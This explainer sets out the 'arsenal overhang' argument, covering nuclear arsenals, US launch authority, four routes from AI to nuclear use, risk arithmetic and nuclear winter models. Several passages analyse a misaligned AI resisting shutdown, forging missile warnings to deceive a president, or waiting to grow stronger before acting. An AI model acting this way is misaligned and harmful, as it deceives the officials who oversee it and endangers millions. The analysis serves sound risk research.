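# Existing Nuclear Arsenals and Catastrophic Risk from Advanced AI: The Arsenal Overhang Argument

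## The argument in brief, today's arsenals, and how a launch is ordered

The arsenal overhang argument is that existing nuclear weapons add to the danger from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Nine states together own about twelve thousand nuclear warheads and keep more than two thousand of them ready to fire at short notice. An AI system that brought about the use of these weapons could therefore cause a catastrophe, meaning many millions of deaths or the collapse of major societies, without inventing or building any weapon. People whom an AI system had misled or rushed could also cause one by using these weapons. On this view, the arsenals are a risk factor, something that raises the probability or severity of a catastrophe without directly causing it.

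Suppose that a misaligned AI, one pursuing goals its developers and users did not intend, tries to stop people from switching it off. To do so with a new disease, it would have to design the pathogen, find a laboratory and someone willing to work there, produce the organism and spread it. States did the equivalent work for nuclear weapons decades ago, so the AI might need only to put a convincing false report of incoming missiles in front of a president who has minutes to respond. Even that would be hard, because the report would have to pass checks by officers and instruments meant to catch errors. Critics also reply that an AI capable of such a deception could do comparable harm by other means, and many strategists believe that nuclear arsenals restrain the states that own them. How much the arsenals add to the risk from AI is therefore an open question.

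Few writers use the phrase "arsenal overhang". "Overhang" comes from AI forecasting, where it means computing power that exists before anyone has written the software to exploit it. *Hardware overhang*, an entry by the forecasting research group AI Impacts, describes a world in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when the software arrives, so one such system would probably soon become many. *Computing Overhang*, from LessWrong, a discussion site where much early writing on AI risk appeared, illustrates the power of software with a benchmark production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better machines accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000.

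In the nuclear version, warheads correspond to idle processors, and an AI that can get those warheads fired corresponds to the new algorithm. The parallel is loose because anyone who can pay for a spare processor, or break into one, can use it, whereas states guard their warheads and have spent decades on procedures to prevent unauthorized use. The size of the overhang depends on those procedures as much as on the number of weapons.

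### The arsenals in 2026

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) publishes a yearly count of the world's nuclear forces. For January 2026, Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the institute's yearbook, arrived at these estimates:

| State | Deployed | Stored | Retired | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 1,020 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 1,342 | 5,042 |
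| China | 34 | 586 | – | 620 |
| France | 280 | 10 | 80 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 105 | – | 225 |
| India | 12 | 178 | – | 190 |
| Pakistan | – | 170 | – | 170 |
| Israel | – | 90 | – | 90 |
| North Korea | – | 60 | – | 60 |
| World | 4,012 | 5,733 | 2,442 | 12,187 |

Deployed warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces. Stored warheads need some preparation before use, such as fitting components and loading the warhead onto a launcher. Retired warheads are waiting to be dismantled. A dash means none or no available figure. The small Chinese and Indian deployments are especially uncertain.

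Between 2,100 and 2,200 of the deployed warheads are on high operational alert on ballistic missiles. Nearly all of these are Russian or American, and France and the United Kingdom hold the rest. The warheads on alert make up a little under a fifth of the world total. They matter most in the example of the false report, because a deception that lasts ten minutes can set off only weapons that are ready within ten minutes. A war that governments enter knowingly and fight for weeks could also use stored warheads.

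The world total of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired weapons. The number of usable warheads, both deployed and stored, rose from 9,614 to 9,745 during 2025. Part of that rise reflects new information that led Kristensen and Korda to raise their estimate of Russia's shorter-range weapons.

New START, the 2010 treaty that limited the long-range nuclear forces of Russia and the United States, expired in February 2026, and the two countries have not replaced it. Its expiry ended both the limits and the declarations of deployments that each side had provided as data. Partly because of those limits, both countries have loaded missiles below capacity. American land-based missiles, for example, carry one warhead each, although some can carry three. By Kristensen and Korda's figures, about 1,300 warheads assigned to American land-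 and submarine-based missiles are in storage, as are about 400 assigned to Russian ones. Either government could now load these onto existing missiles without making new warheads. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the press release for its yearbook, forecasts that both countries' deployments will probably rise in the coming years.

China is expanding its arsenal faster than any other nuclear state. The arsenal grew from about 600 warheads to about 620 during 2025, and by January 2026 China had loaded hundreds of missiles into three large silo fields in the north. SIPRI estimates that even if China passes 1,000 warheads by 2030, it will have only about a quarter as many usable warheads as Russia or the United States has now. The change in readiness may matter more than the growth in numbers. China has long stored its warheads apart from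 its missiles, but it now seems to keep a few dozen with operational forces, and it is developing an early-warning system. A state that has warheads on its missiles and sensors to detect an attack can launch those missiles in response to a warning alone.

### Who may order a launch, and when

A second strike is a state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, traces its importance to the late 1950s and the doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If two opponents both have weapons that would survive a first strike, each can expect devastating retaliation, and neither has reason to attack first. States usually rely on submarines to guarantee this ability, because an attacker would struggle to find them all at once. But submarines can also be destabilizing, because one patrolling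 close to another state's coast can strike it much sooner than a missile fired from another continent, leaving less time to respond.

A government that doubts whether its weapons or its leaders would survive an attack has two other ways to make retaliation credible. It can launch on warning, firing in response to sensor reports of an incoming attack before any warhead has landed. Or it can predelegate, giving subordinates authority in advance to use nuclear weapons if they cannot reach the leadership. President Eisenhower gave some American commanders such authority in the late 1950s. Both practices make a disarming attack less tempting, but they also create risks that matter to the overhang argument. Launch on warning allows a mistaken report to start a war, and predelegation increases the number of people whose error or deception could start one.

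In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), a short briefing paper for members of Congress, derives this sole authority from the president's role as commander in chief. Military advisers may counsel the president, and they must then transmit and carry out the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020) states that the president needs no agreement from those advisers or from Congress. Sole authority speeds up a response to a real attack and limits the number of people who could order a response to a false alarm, but it also means that one person's mistaken belief is enough to trigger a launch order.

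### From sensor report to order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, networks, people and procedures a state uses to detect an attack and order a launch. The American system is the best documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that it may include as many as 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The Department of Defense is replacing many of them.

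A launch on warning would begin with satellites that detect the heat of rocket motors, followed by radars that track the missiles in flight. As an important safeguard, officers at the warning centres judge whether the signals show a real attack. The two kinds of sensor work on different physical principles, so a fabricated attack would have to produce convincing signals on both. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) says that if the system identifies an attack, or merely an anomalous event, the president joins an emergency conference with the secretary of defense and other advisers. The advisers explain the sensor readings and set out the options for a response.

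Then the president decides. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one launched from a submarine can take much less. Detection and assessment take up the first part of that time, and the mechanical and administrative steps of a launch take up the last. The Congressional Research Service reports that analysts therefore estimate the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information, review the options and choose. Some analysts outside the government argue that this time pressure could lead to accidental use, and they want the United States to give up the option of prompt launch.

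According to IBTimes UK's *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes?*, the president orders a launch by proving his or her identity with personal codes, nicknamed the "biscuit", and the order travels over secure communications. The crews who receive it check that the message is authentic, but they have no means of checking whether the reasons for it are sound. Once a ballistic missile has left its silo or submarine, nobody can call it back.

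Most of the protection against a mistaken launch thus comes from the people who interpret the warning before it reaches the president. The later steps guard against an order from someone without the authority to give it, but they offer little protection if the president's own order is wrong. A launch without any warning of attack would follow the same steps after the decision, with more time for argument beforehand. The other nuclear states have different arrangements, and all nine keep the details secret, so conclusions from the American case apply only partly to the others.

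### Four routes from AI to nuclear use

Researchers classify the dangers in several ways. Rethink Priorities' literature review, *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war*, lists four pathways, including a weakened second strike and the delegation of launch authority to machines. *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, uses three categories: AI inside NC3, AI that alters the balance between nuclear forces, and AI in conventional weapons that become entangled with nuclear ones. In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) examine six scenarios and conclude that AI in and around nuclear weapons has a significantly higher potential for global catastrophe than autonomous conventional weapons.

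All three works deal mainly with military AI or with narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks. The overhang argument also has to cover a highly capable system with aims of its own, which might not be part of any military. To include such a system, it helps to distinguish four routes to a launch by who makes the decision and what has gone wrong with it: direct unauthorized control, deception of people with authority, faulty advice or warning inside NC3, and AI-driven rivalry.

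Direct unauthorized control means that an AI system, or a person using one, makes weapons fire without an order from anyone entitled to give it. Films depict this route, but the physical setup of the arsenals makes it difficult. An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, pointed out that American nuclear weapons are not networked and hackers cannot reach them directly. Many are on submarines whose positions are closely guarded secrets. This is good evidence against a takeover of the missiles themselves, but weaker evidence against an attack on the communications that carry orders to the crews. A forged order that passed every check would have the same effect as a takeover. The communications systems are also changing. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* warns that the Pentagon's plan to integrate nuclear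 and conventional command systems could allow accidental nuclear use through misconfigured software.

An AI system could cause a launch without breaking the procedure by deceiving someone with the authority to order one. A president, or a commander with predelegated authority, would give a valid order for a false reason, perhaps because of planted sensor data, forged intelligence or a synthetic recording of a foreign leader. The AI would need no access to any weapon. Sole authority and the ten-minute limit make this easier, because the AI has to mislead only one person, who has little time to look for other evidence. The warning officers and their two kinds of sensor make it harder. A slower deception, fed into a crisis over days through intelligence reports and news, would avoid the sensors but give more people a chance to notice.

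AI could cause harm that nobody intends if a state installs it in its own NC3 and it gives faulty advice or warnings. At a February 2026 meeting held by the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, participants sorted the possible uses of AI in nuclear systems into eight kinds: research, monitoring, decision-making, planning, communications, maintenance, force management and force direction. The federation's report on the meeting, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), records broad agreement that the danger varies greatly among these uses. Participants considered research relatively safe but thought decision support could be extremely risky. Kristensen and Korda assume that states now use AI mainly in supporting roles such as predictive maintenance, though secrecy makes this hard to confirm.

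Keeping a human in the loop, which means requiring that a person decide whether to use a weapon, does not close this route. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) warns that operators may have neither the time nor the information to challenge a machine's wrong answer. Daryl Kimball, in Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), adds that people tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgment, a tendency called automation bias, which he expects to be strongest under stress. The extreme case would be a state that let a machine launch without any human decision. The launch would still be authorized, in the sense that the state had chosen the arrangement, but the only remaining safeguard would be the machine's accuracy.

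In AI-driven rivalry, competition over AI, or the military advantages that AI brings, leads people to start a war they would otherwise have avoided. This could happen without a hostile or malfunctioning AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that destabilizing advances could upset the balance of power and raise the odds of conflict between great powers. The Federation of American Scientists notes that if AI helped one state find the hidden missiles and submarines another relies on for a second strike, the threatened state might feel compelled to use its weapons before it lost them. The analysts whom Rodriguez (2026) interviewed in *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* think AI probably will not give a state this ability, while Pimpale argues that a large enough lead in AI could. Even the fear that a rival has this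 ability may be dangerous, because a government has to act on what it believes the rival can do.

Some commentators regard this route as the most realistic of the four. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary, argues that researchers and policymakers have focused on the fear of machines launching missiles and neglected more likely dangers. Conventional war already puts nuclear forces at risk, even without AI. SIPRI reports that in May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, and that both governments then took steps to avoid escalation. AI-enabled targeting could make such attacks faster and more frequent, and leave governments less time to avoid escalation.

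## The argument as theory: premises, arithmetic and the substitution objection

*When Bits Split Atoms*, an essay on the blog Atoms vs Bits, makes the overhang argument more directly than the military literature does. The essay starts from three premises: an AI catastrophe is more likely to come early, from one of the first systems able to cause one, than late; such a system would use the easiest means it could find; and the easiest means is the nuclear arsenal that states have already built. It concludes that most of the risk of catastrophe from AI involves nuclear weapons.

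The essay puts the chance of nuclear war at 35%, the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do) at 50%, and the chance that AGI turns out badly at 50%. Multiplying the last two gives a 25% chance of bad AGI. The share of that 25% that involves nuclear weapons is very sensitive to how probable the three linked claims are. If each claim has an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is 51%, which barely supports the word "most". At 70% each, it is 34%. A reader could therefore think every claim probable and still reject the conclusion. Both figures are minimums, since a later and stronger AI might also choose nuclear weapons, but nothing in the three claims is a reason to expect that.

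The total probability of nuclear war depends on whether the 35% figure already includes wars that AI would cause. Suppose all the figures cover the same period and each claim has an 80% chance. Nuclear catastrophe caused by AI then has a probability of about 13%. If that 13% is part of the 35%, AI accounts for more than a third of the risk of nuclear war. If the 35% covers only other causes, and these are independent of AI, the total rises to about 43%.

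An AI that uses nuclear weapons because they are easiest may have another method that would work nearly as well. Abolishing nuclear weapons might therefore prevent few AI catastrophes, even if almost all of them would involve these weapons. The essay's proposals on warhead numbers and no first use (a promise not to be the first to use nuclear weapons) would lower the risk from AI only where its other methods would have failed.

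### Which is the risk factor, the arsenal or the AI?

*Nuclear arms reduction to lower AI risk*, an entry in the philanthropic Future Fund's 2022 ideas competition, makes a more modest case. It calls launch-ready nuclear weapons an existential risk in their own right and adds that a powerful AI hostile to humans could manipulate them to further its goals. It claims only that the subject deserves more research, not that most AI catastrophes would happen this way. Its wording also covers threats, since an AI might further its goals by threatening to cause a war.

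One reader strongly agrees with the proposal, arguing that only a handful of weapons threaten all eight billion people and that people should consider these before weapons nobody has yet imagined. Another suggests that neutralizing all nuclear weapons could be part of a "pivotal act", a decisive step that the developers of the first very powerful AI might take to make the world safe. AI would then remove the overhang. However, the attempt would be dangerous because a state that saw someone disabling its weapons could not easily distinguish a benevolent project from the start of a disarming attack.

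The academic literature often reverses these roles, treating AI as the risk factor and nuclear war as the source of danger. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) takes its definitions from the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential through extinction, permanent collapse or lasting tyranny. His risk factors also include anything that leaves people less able to respond to such a catastrophe. His standard example is a war between great powers, which might not end civilization but could push the states involved to use nuclear or biological weapons, or to develop worse ones.

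Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen draw a causal diagram from present-day AI, through its effects on states, companies and public information, to the main sources of existential risk. On the path to nuclear war, an AI arms race increases tension between two nuclear states, their competition becomes military, and a nuclear first strike becomes more likely. Cyber operations may add to the danger if one state becomes better at protecting its own secrets or at reading its opponent's. None of these steps requires AGI or an AI with aims of its own. But Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen aim to show that such paths exist, not to estimate how likely they are. They also leave aside AI's benefits, so their analysis cannot establish whether AI makes nuclear war more likely on balance.

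The AI Frontiers commentary likewise treats AI as a risk factor. It argues that arms racing, miscalculation and the speed of machines make humans more likely to start a nuclear war, but that AI will not start one itself, because governments are unlikely ever to delegate the launch decision to machines. Even if governments never do, an AI could start a war by deceiving a president.

Whether the AI or the arsenal counts as the risk factor depends partly on how one describes the event. Suppose an AI forges a warning and a president launches in response. A nuclear specialist would call this a nuclear war that AI made more likely, while an AI specialist would call it an AI attack that the arsenals made possible. The war needed both, so removing either would have prevented it. Nobody can therefore divide the blame into shares that add up to 100%, and anyone who adds an estimate of nuclear risk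 to an estimate of AI risk may count the same war twice.

### Calculating the added risk

Added risk is the probability of catastrophe from AI with today's arsenals, minus the probability if those arsenals were absent or much smaller. The size of this difference depends on how capable the AI is. Let c stand for the level of capability at which a hostile or failing AI first acts, and let p(c) be the probability that it first acts at that level. Let A(c) be the chance that catastrophe follows if today's arsenals exist, and B(c) the chance if they do not. Then:

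added risk = Σ p(c) × [A(c) − B(c)]

The symbol Σ means adding up the product for every level of capability. A very weak AI contributes nothing because it fails with or without arsenals, and a very strong one contributes little if it would succeed either way. Most of the added risk therefore comes from AIs in between, which are capable enough to bring about a nuclear war but not to cause a comparable disaster by other means.

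The numbers here illustrate the formula and are not estimates. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a hostile AI ever acts, that 30% of such cases fall inside the window, and that an AI in the window succeeds 20% of the time. Multiplying the three gives an added risk of 0.6 percentage points. If only 3% of cases fall inside the window, the added risk is 0.06 points.

The 10% in this example is similar to Ord's estimate, cited by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, of a one in ten chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the coming century. Ord's figure, however, is the chance of a disaster and not merely of an attempt. There is no comparable estimate for the share of cases inside the window, and that share alone changes the answer by a factor of ten. Even the lower answer may be worth acting on. If a nuclear catastrophe killed 100 million people, an added risk of 0.06 percentage points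 would mean 60,000 expected deaths, and one of 0.6 points would mean 600,000.

The formula assumes that the arsenals have no effect on when an AI acts, but an AI that saw an opportunity in them might act earlier. The arsenals could conceivably lower the overall danger by tempting a weak AI into an attempt that would probably fail, which would reveal its intentions before it grew stronger. But an AI that judged its prospects well would take a 20% chance of success only if waiting offered it a lower one. The arsenals would therefore help only if the AI was impatient or overconfident, and it would be reckless to rely on that.

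The formula, as applied in the example, also leaves out any restraint that arsenals place on states. In an interview with the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy argued that contests between nuclear powers depend less on which side is stronger than on which has more resolve. If he is right, a state that fell behind in AI could still protect itself with its arsenal, and abolishing the arsenals might make some AI-driven wars more likely. Such wars would raise B(c) and could make A(c) − B(c) negative.

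### The substitution objection

The substitution objection is that an AI able to exploit nuclear weapons could do comparable harm by other means, so the arsenals add little to the risk. The objection is stronger the harder the weapons are to exploit. A system skilled enough in hacking, forgery and persuasion to get past a nuclear state's safeguards could perhaps also talk a laboratory into making a pathogen, or disable the power grids of several countries. If so, the window in which an AI could exploit the arsenals but not do comparable harm without them would be narrow or might not exist.

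How far the alternatives reduce the added risk depends on how many attempts the AI gets. If it can try every route, the arsenals make a difference whenever the nuclear route works and all the others fail. If people would stop it after one attempt, it would choose the route with the best chance, and the arsenals matter only if that is the nuclear route. The table shows both cases for three imaginary systems, assuming in the fourth column that success by one route is independent of success by another.

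| Imaginary AI | Chance by nuclear route | Chance by other means | Added by arsenals, if it can try everything | Added by arsenals, if it gets one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the window | 20% | 0% | 20 points | 20 points |
| Stronger | 60% | 50% | 30 points | 10 points |
| Very strong | 90% | 95% | 4.5 points | 0 points |

The middle row shows that arsenals can still matter a good deal to an AI that has other options, as long as those options are unreliable. Even the last row is not negligible if very strong systems are common. If the 70% of hostile AIs outside the window in the earlier example are all very strong and can try everything, they would add another 0.3 percentage points, about half as much as the cases inside the window. Treating the routes as independent is generous, though. The same alert officials or defensive software might stop both a forged missile attack and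 an engineered epidemic, and a second route would then help the AI less than these figures suggest.

One reply to the objection is that developers improve AI systems in steps, so a system that can only just cause a nuclear war should exist before one that has many ways to cause a catastrophe. This ordering matters only if an AI acts during the interval between the two. If the first hostile act were equally likely at any time over five years, it would have a 30% chance of falling within an interval of eighteen months, but only a 3% chance of falling within one of under two months. Rapid progress in AI would shorten the interval and so reduce this part of the added risk, although it might increase the total danger.

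A misaligned AI might also choose to wait. If it can plan well enough to deceive a nuclear state, it can probably see that it would do better after another year of improvement. But its developers might retrain it or replace it with a system that has different goals, so by waiting it could lose its only chance. Whether waiting is the better choice depends on how closely developers watch their systems and how often they replace them. The first claim in *When Bits Split Atoms*, that catastrophe is more likely early than late, depends on whether such an AI would wait.

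Putting all AIs on one scale of capability is also a simplification. A system might be excellent at designing molecules and poor at deceiving military officers, or the reverse. If dangerous skill in biology came first, hostile AIs would have a substitute for the arsenals before they could exploit them, and the window might never open. The reply that weaker AIs come first therefore depends on the order in which these skills develop.

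A hostile AI would also need a reason to want a nuclear war, which could destroy the data centres, power stations and factories it depended on. A misaligned AI may want only to gain power or avoid being switched off, and the easiest way to cause a catastrophe is not necessarily the easiest way to do either. These points weaken the essay's second claim for any AI that needs an industrial society to survive. They do little to weaken it for an AI that values destruction, miscalculates how far a war would spread, or uses the threat of war to extract concessions.

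The strongest reply to the substitution objection is that errors need no intent. Without missiles to trigger, a faulty warning system would not kill people in some other way. For errors, then, B(c) is close to zero, and nearly all of A(c) counts as added risk. Maas and colleagues distinguish AI used in, around and against nuclear weapons and their command systems, and only the last requires an adversary. However, this reply moves the argument away from hostile superhuman systems. It shows that arsenals make AI more dangerous, but the danger is mostly the familiar one of accidental war.

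In a review for Rethink Priorities, Oliver Guest estimated that nuclear war over the next thirty years is about 30% more likely than it would be if narrow AI had no effect on it. This is a relative increase, so if the risk without AI's effect were 10%, for example, it would rise to 13%. Guest attributed roughly 45% of the increase to weaker second-strike forces, 30% to delegated launch authority, 20% to worse information for leaders and 5% to autonomous conventional weapons. In the 10% example, these come to 1.35, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.15 percentage points.

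The total of 3 percentage points is five times the larger answer above for hostile AI. The comparison is rough because Guest's figures rest on his own judgment, without a formal model, and on reading he did mainly in early 2022. They also assume that no transformative AI (AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution) arrives in those thirty years, whereas the example is about AI that powerful. Still, the comparison suggests that most of the risk arsenals add could come from AI that nobody would call hostile.

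Guest gives reasons to doubt his own pathways. A government that wanted to convince its enemies that retaliation was certain could claim to have handed the decision to a machine, since outsiders couldn't easily check. He also got the impression from notes on SIPRI workshops with senior officials that participants thought such delegation would be crazy. Less dramatic failures seem harder to dismiss. Leaders might keep formal control but trust a machine's false alarm. They might also fire when their screens showed no attack, because they knew AI had made hacking easier and believed someone had blinded their sensors. This could happen even if no AI had falsified anything.

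Defenders of the overhang argument can also reply that arsenals already exist, whereas each step in making a new pathogen or weapon gives people a chance to notice. But production is only one of the obstacles, and states protect warheads more heavily than they protect most laboratories. Other dangerous things, such as power grids, chemical plants and stored pathogens, also exist already. Few of these could kill as many people as a nuclear war, however, which gives some support to the Future Fund reader's remark that only a handful of weapons threaten the whole world.

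### Which premises are empirical

Most of the dispute is about facts, some of which are hard to obtain. A(c) for a given AI system depends partly on whether the system could deceive warning officers or leaders, which exercises with people in simulated crises can help test. It also depends on how exposed nuclear systems are to hacking. Rethink Priorities notes that some use very little technology. British submarine captains, for instance, carry letters in a safe that tell them what to do after a nuclear attack. An AI would find it hard to alter those letters, but it might still mislead a captain about whether an attack had taken place.

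Another factual question is whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen find the case that cybersecurity favours attackers persuasive, but acknowledge that others dispute it. Guest points out that states could use the same AI tools to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems, which might make nuclear war less likely than it is now. The answer could change over time, so testing today's systems would not settle the question for later ones.

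B(c), the chance of catastrophe without arsenals, is also a factual matter, and most of the evidence on it comes from outside nuclear studies. For example, if tests of how much AI helps people make biological weapons showed that biological attacks had become easy, the added risk from nuclear arsenals would fall even though the world had become more dangerous. The added risk also depends on how severe a catastrophe is being considered. A substitute that killed ten million people would count as a catastrophe but would not replace a war that killed a billion. The added risk may differ again for extinction, which the research organization RAND has studied separately.

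The quantity p(c) is the hardest to estimate because it describes the behaviour of AI systems that do not yet exist. Researchers can observe whether present systems exceed their authority or hide what they are doing, but a system too weak to threaten a nuclear state may behave differently from one strong enough to do so. Researchers might get direct evidence about the stronger system only once the window had opened.

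## Physical models: how much harm existing arsenals could do

The overhang argument depends on existing arsenals being large enough to cause a catastrophe, and the explosions alone would probably cause one. In the smallest war that Xia, Robock and colleagues modelled in a 2022 *Nature Food* study, India and Pakistan explode a hundred weapons of roughly Hiroshima size over cities, directly killing 27 million people. In the largest, the United States, Russia, China and several American allies are attacked, and 360 million people die directly.

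Scientists disagree about what would happen to everyone else. If enough soot from burning cities reached the upper atmosphere, it would cause cooling and crop failure, known as nuclear winter, which could starve people in countries that took no part in the war. The dispute affects how much the arsenals add to the risk from AI, because an AI might find several other ways to kill tens of millions of people but far fewer ways to starve billions.

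### From detonation to famine

Early research on nuclear war focused on explosions and fallout, according to *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, an overview written for a United Nations panel. Climate scientists first warned of nuclear winter in the 1980s. The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that Congress requested, traces step by step how nuclear war could affect the environment and describes what remains unknown at each step.

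The flash of a nuclear explosion ignites combustible material kilometres away. The blast wave then wrecks buildings and vehicles and starts more fires, although it can also blow out flames. Researchers can estimate the resulting soot by multiplying the area that burns, the fuel per square metre, the share of that fuel that burns, and the soot produced per kilogram burned. Suppose an area of 10 square kilometres holds 20 kilograms of fuel per square metre, all of it burns, and 2% of it becomes soot. The fire then produces 4,000 tonnes of soot. A hundred such fires produce 0.4 million tonnes, or 0.4 teragrams (Tg).

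How long soot stays in the atmosphere depends on how high it rises. In the troposphere, the lowest layer, rain and other processes remove most smoke particles within about a week. In the stratosphere, which begins 7 to 20 km up depending on latitude, there is almost no rain and particles can stay for years. Soot can also rise further on its own, because it absorbs sunlight and warms the surrounding air. The National Academies report that smoke from the Australian wildfires rose this way from 14 km to 30 km between January and March 2020.

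Smoke rises highest from a firestorm, in which many fires merge under a single column of hot air that draws in wind from every side. The smoke from the Hamburg firestorm of 1943 reached an estimated 9 to 12 km. Hiroshima also had a firestorm, but the fire in Nagasaki covered about a quarter as much area as the one in Hiroshima. Researchers suspect the fire was smaller because Nagasaki had less fuel and more gaps between buildings, and because hills shielded part of the city from the flash.

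Soot in the stratosphere blocks sunlight. Comparing several models, the National Academies found that each teragram (Tg) of soot reduces the sunlight reaching the ground by about 2.7 watts per square metre, up to roughly 5 Tg. Beyond that, each teragram has less effect because less light remains to block. With less sunlight, the ground cools, rainfall declines and crops fail to ripen. Famine follows if people cannot replace the lost harvest with stored food, animal feed or imports.

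### How many people might starve

Xia and colleagues put six amounts of soot into a climate model. They passed the resulting temperature, rainfall and sunlight to a model of four major crops, and the changes in the ocean to a model of fisheries. They then calculated the calories available in each country in the second year, assuming people had eaten all stored food in the first. In the results below, countries stop trading food, and people eat half the grain that would have fed livestock. Each survivor gets 1,911 kilocalories a day, and everyone else gets nothing. A kiloton (kt) is the explosive force of a thousand tonnes of TNT.

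| Soot | Weapons on cities | Yield of each | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 100 | 15 kt | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 Tg | 250 | 15 kt | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 Tg | 250 | 50 kt | 97 million | 1.43 billion |
| 37 Tg | 250 | 100 kt | 127 million | 2.08 billion |
| 47 Tg | 500 | 100 kt | 164 million | 2.51 billion |
| 150 Tg | 4,400 | 100 kt | 360 million | 5.34 billion |

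The first five rows cover wars between India and Pakistan, and the last covers the war among the major powers. All six use the 2010 population of 6.7 billion without subtracting the people the explosions killed, so adding the last two columns would count some people twice.

Maximum cooling over farmland ranges from 1.5 °C with 5 Tg to 14.8 °C with 150 Tg. Crop calories fall by 7% with 5 Tg, by up to half with 47 Tg and by about 90% with 150 Tg. Even a 7% drop would be larger than any recorded worldwide since 1961.

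The assumption about trade matters most at the low end. Xia and colleagues calculate that if trade stopped and harvests did not change, countries could feed only 94.8% of the world's people, leaving about 350 million without food. That is more than the 255 million in the table's first row, where people also eat some of the animals' grain. The hunger in that row therefore comes mainly from the halt in trade. If the world shared its food equally, there would be enough for everyone in the 5 Tg case without any change in diet, and even in the 47 Tg case if households also wasted no food and all the livestock's grain went to people. In the 150 Tg case, even these measures together would not feed everyone.

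Other omissions push the estimates in both directions. The model leaves out farmers switching to hardier crops, and emergency foods such as seaweed or protein grown from methane, which could save many lives if people could produce them quickly enough. It also leaves out fuel and fertilizer shortages, radioactive contamination and damage from ultraviolet light. The ultraviolet damage could be serious. *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (Mills et al., 2014) calculated that 5 Tg of soot would destroy 20% to 50% of the ozone over populated areas.

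### Why the models disagree

The famine estimates assume a given amount of soot high in the atmosphere, and critics doubt that so much would get there. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner and colleagues (2018) at Los Alamos National Laboratory modeled the war in the table's first row, including the fires. In their simulations, the fires produced about 3.7 Tg of soot, not far short of the 5 Tg usually assumed, but nearly all of it stayed below about 12 km, where weather soon removed it. The effect on global temperature was small and faded within five years, and none of the simulations produced a nuclear winter.

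The same team ran its climate model with 5 Tg of soot placed between 9 and 13 km and got roughly the cooling that earlier studies had found. The disagreement is therefore mostly about smoke rather than how the climate responds to it. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020) compared the Los Alamos work with that of Mills and colleagues and likewise traced their opposite conclusions to the source of the soot and the kind of fire.

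Estimates of how much fuel cities contain vary widely. Surveys cited by the National Academies put the average for American cities at 14 to 21 kilograms per square metre. Some nuclear winter studies instead assume about 11 tonnes per resident. In a district with 20,000 people per square kilometre, that would be 220 kilograms per square metre, more than ten times the American average. Crowded city centres may well hold that much, but the per-resident rule is unreliable, since a survey of Washington, DC found anything from 3 to 38 tonnes per person, depending on land use.

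Fuel also affects whether a firestorm forms. Robock and other critics objected that Reisner and colleagues had simulated a district around a country club in Atlanta, with a steady wind and dry air. All three conditions tend to keep smoke low. Moist air can raise a plume by several kilometres because condensing water releases heat, although the resulting rain washes out some of the soot. However, the Los Alamos fire model overstated the amount of soot by turning all the carbon in the burned fuel into soot.

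Even when a firestorm forms, the two groups disagree about how much soot stays in the atmosphere. Nuclear winter studies commonly assume that rain removes 20% of it at the start and the other 80% remains. In a 2019 reply to their critics, the Los Alamos researchers raised the fuel load enough to produce a firestorm, but still only about 6% of the soot reached the stratosphere. The two percentages measure slightly different things, because soot that first stops just below the stratosphere can rise into it later, but the gap is wide enough to matter more than any remaining disagreement about crops.

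Wagman and colleagues, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, found that either side could be right, depending on the target. According to ZME Science, their simulations of a regional war gave 1 to 1.5 °C of global cooling if dense city centres burned, about three times the effect of the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo. Fires in suburbs had little or no effect. Stratospheric soot fell to about a third of its starting amount in two to three years in their model, compared with more than eight years in the model that Mills and colleagues used. The same war would therefore ruin several more harvests in the model used by Mills and colleagues.

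Evidence from nature does not settle the matter. Xia and colleagues cite rising wildfire smoke in support of their model, while Reisner and colleagues cite forest fires and eruptions in support of theirs. Wildfires do show that soot can lift itself, but the largest recent ones put at most about 0.02 Tg of soot into the stratosphere, 1/250 of the amount in the smallest case in the table.

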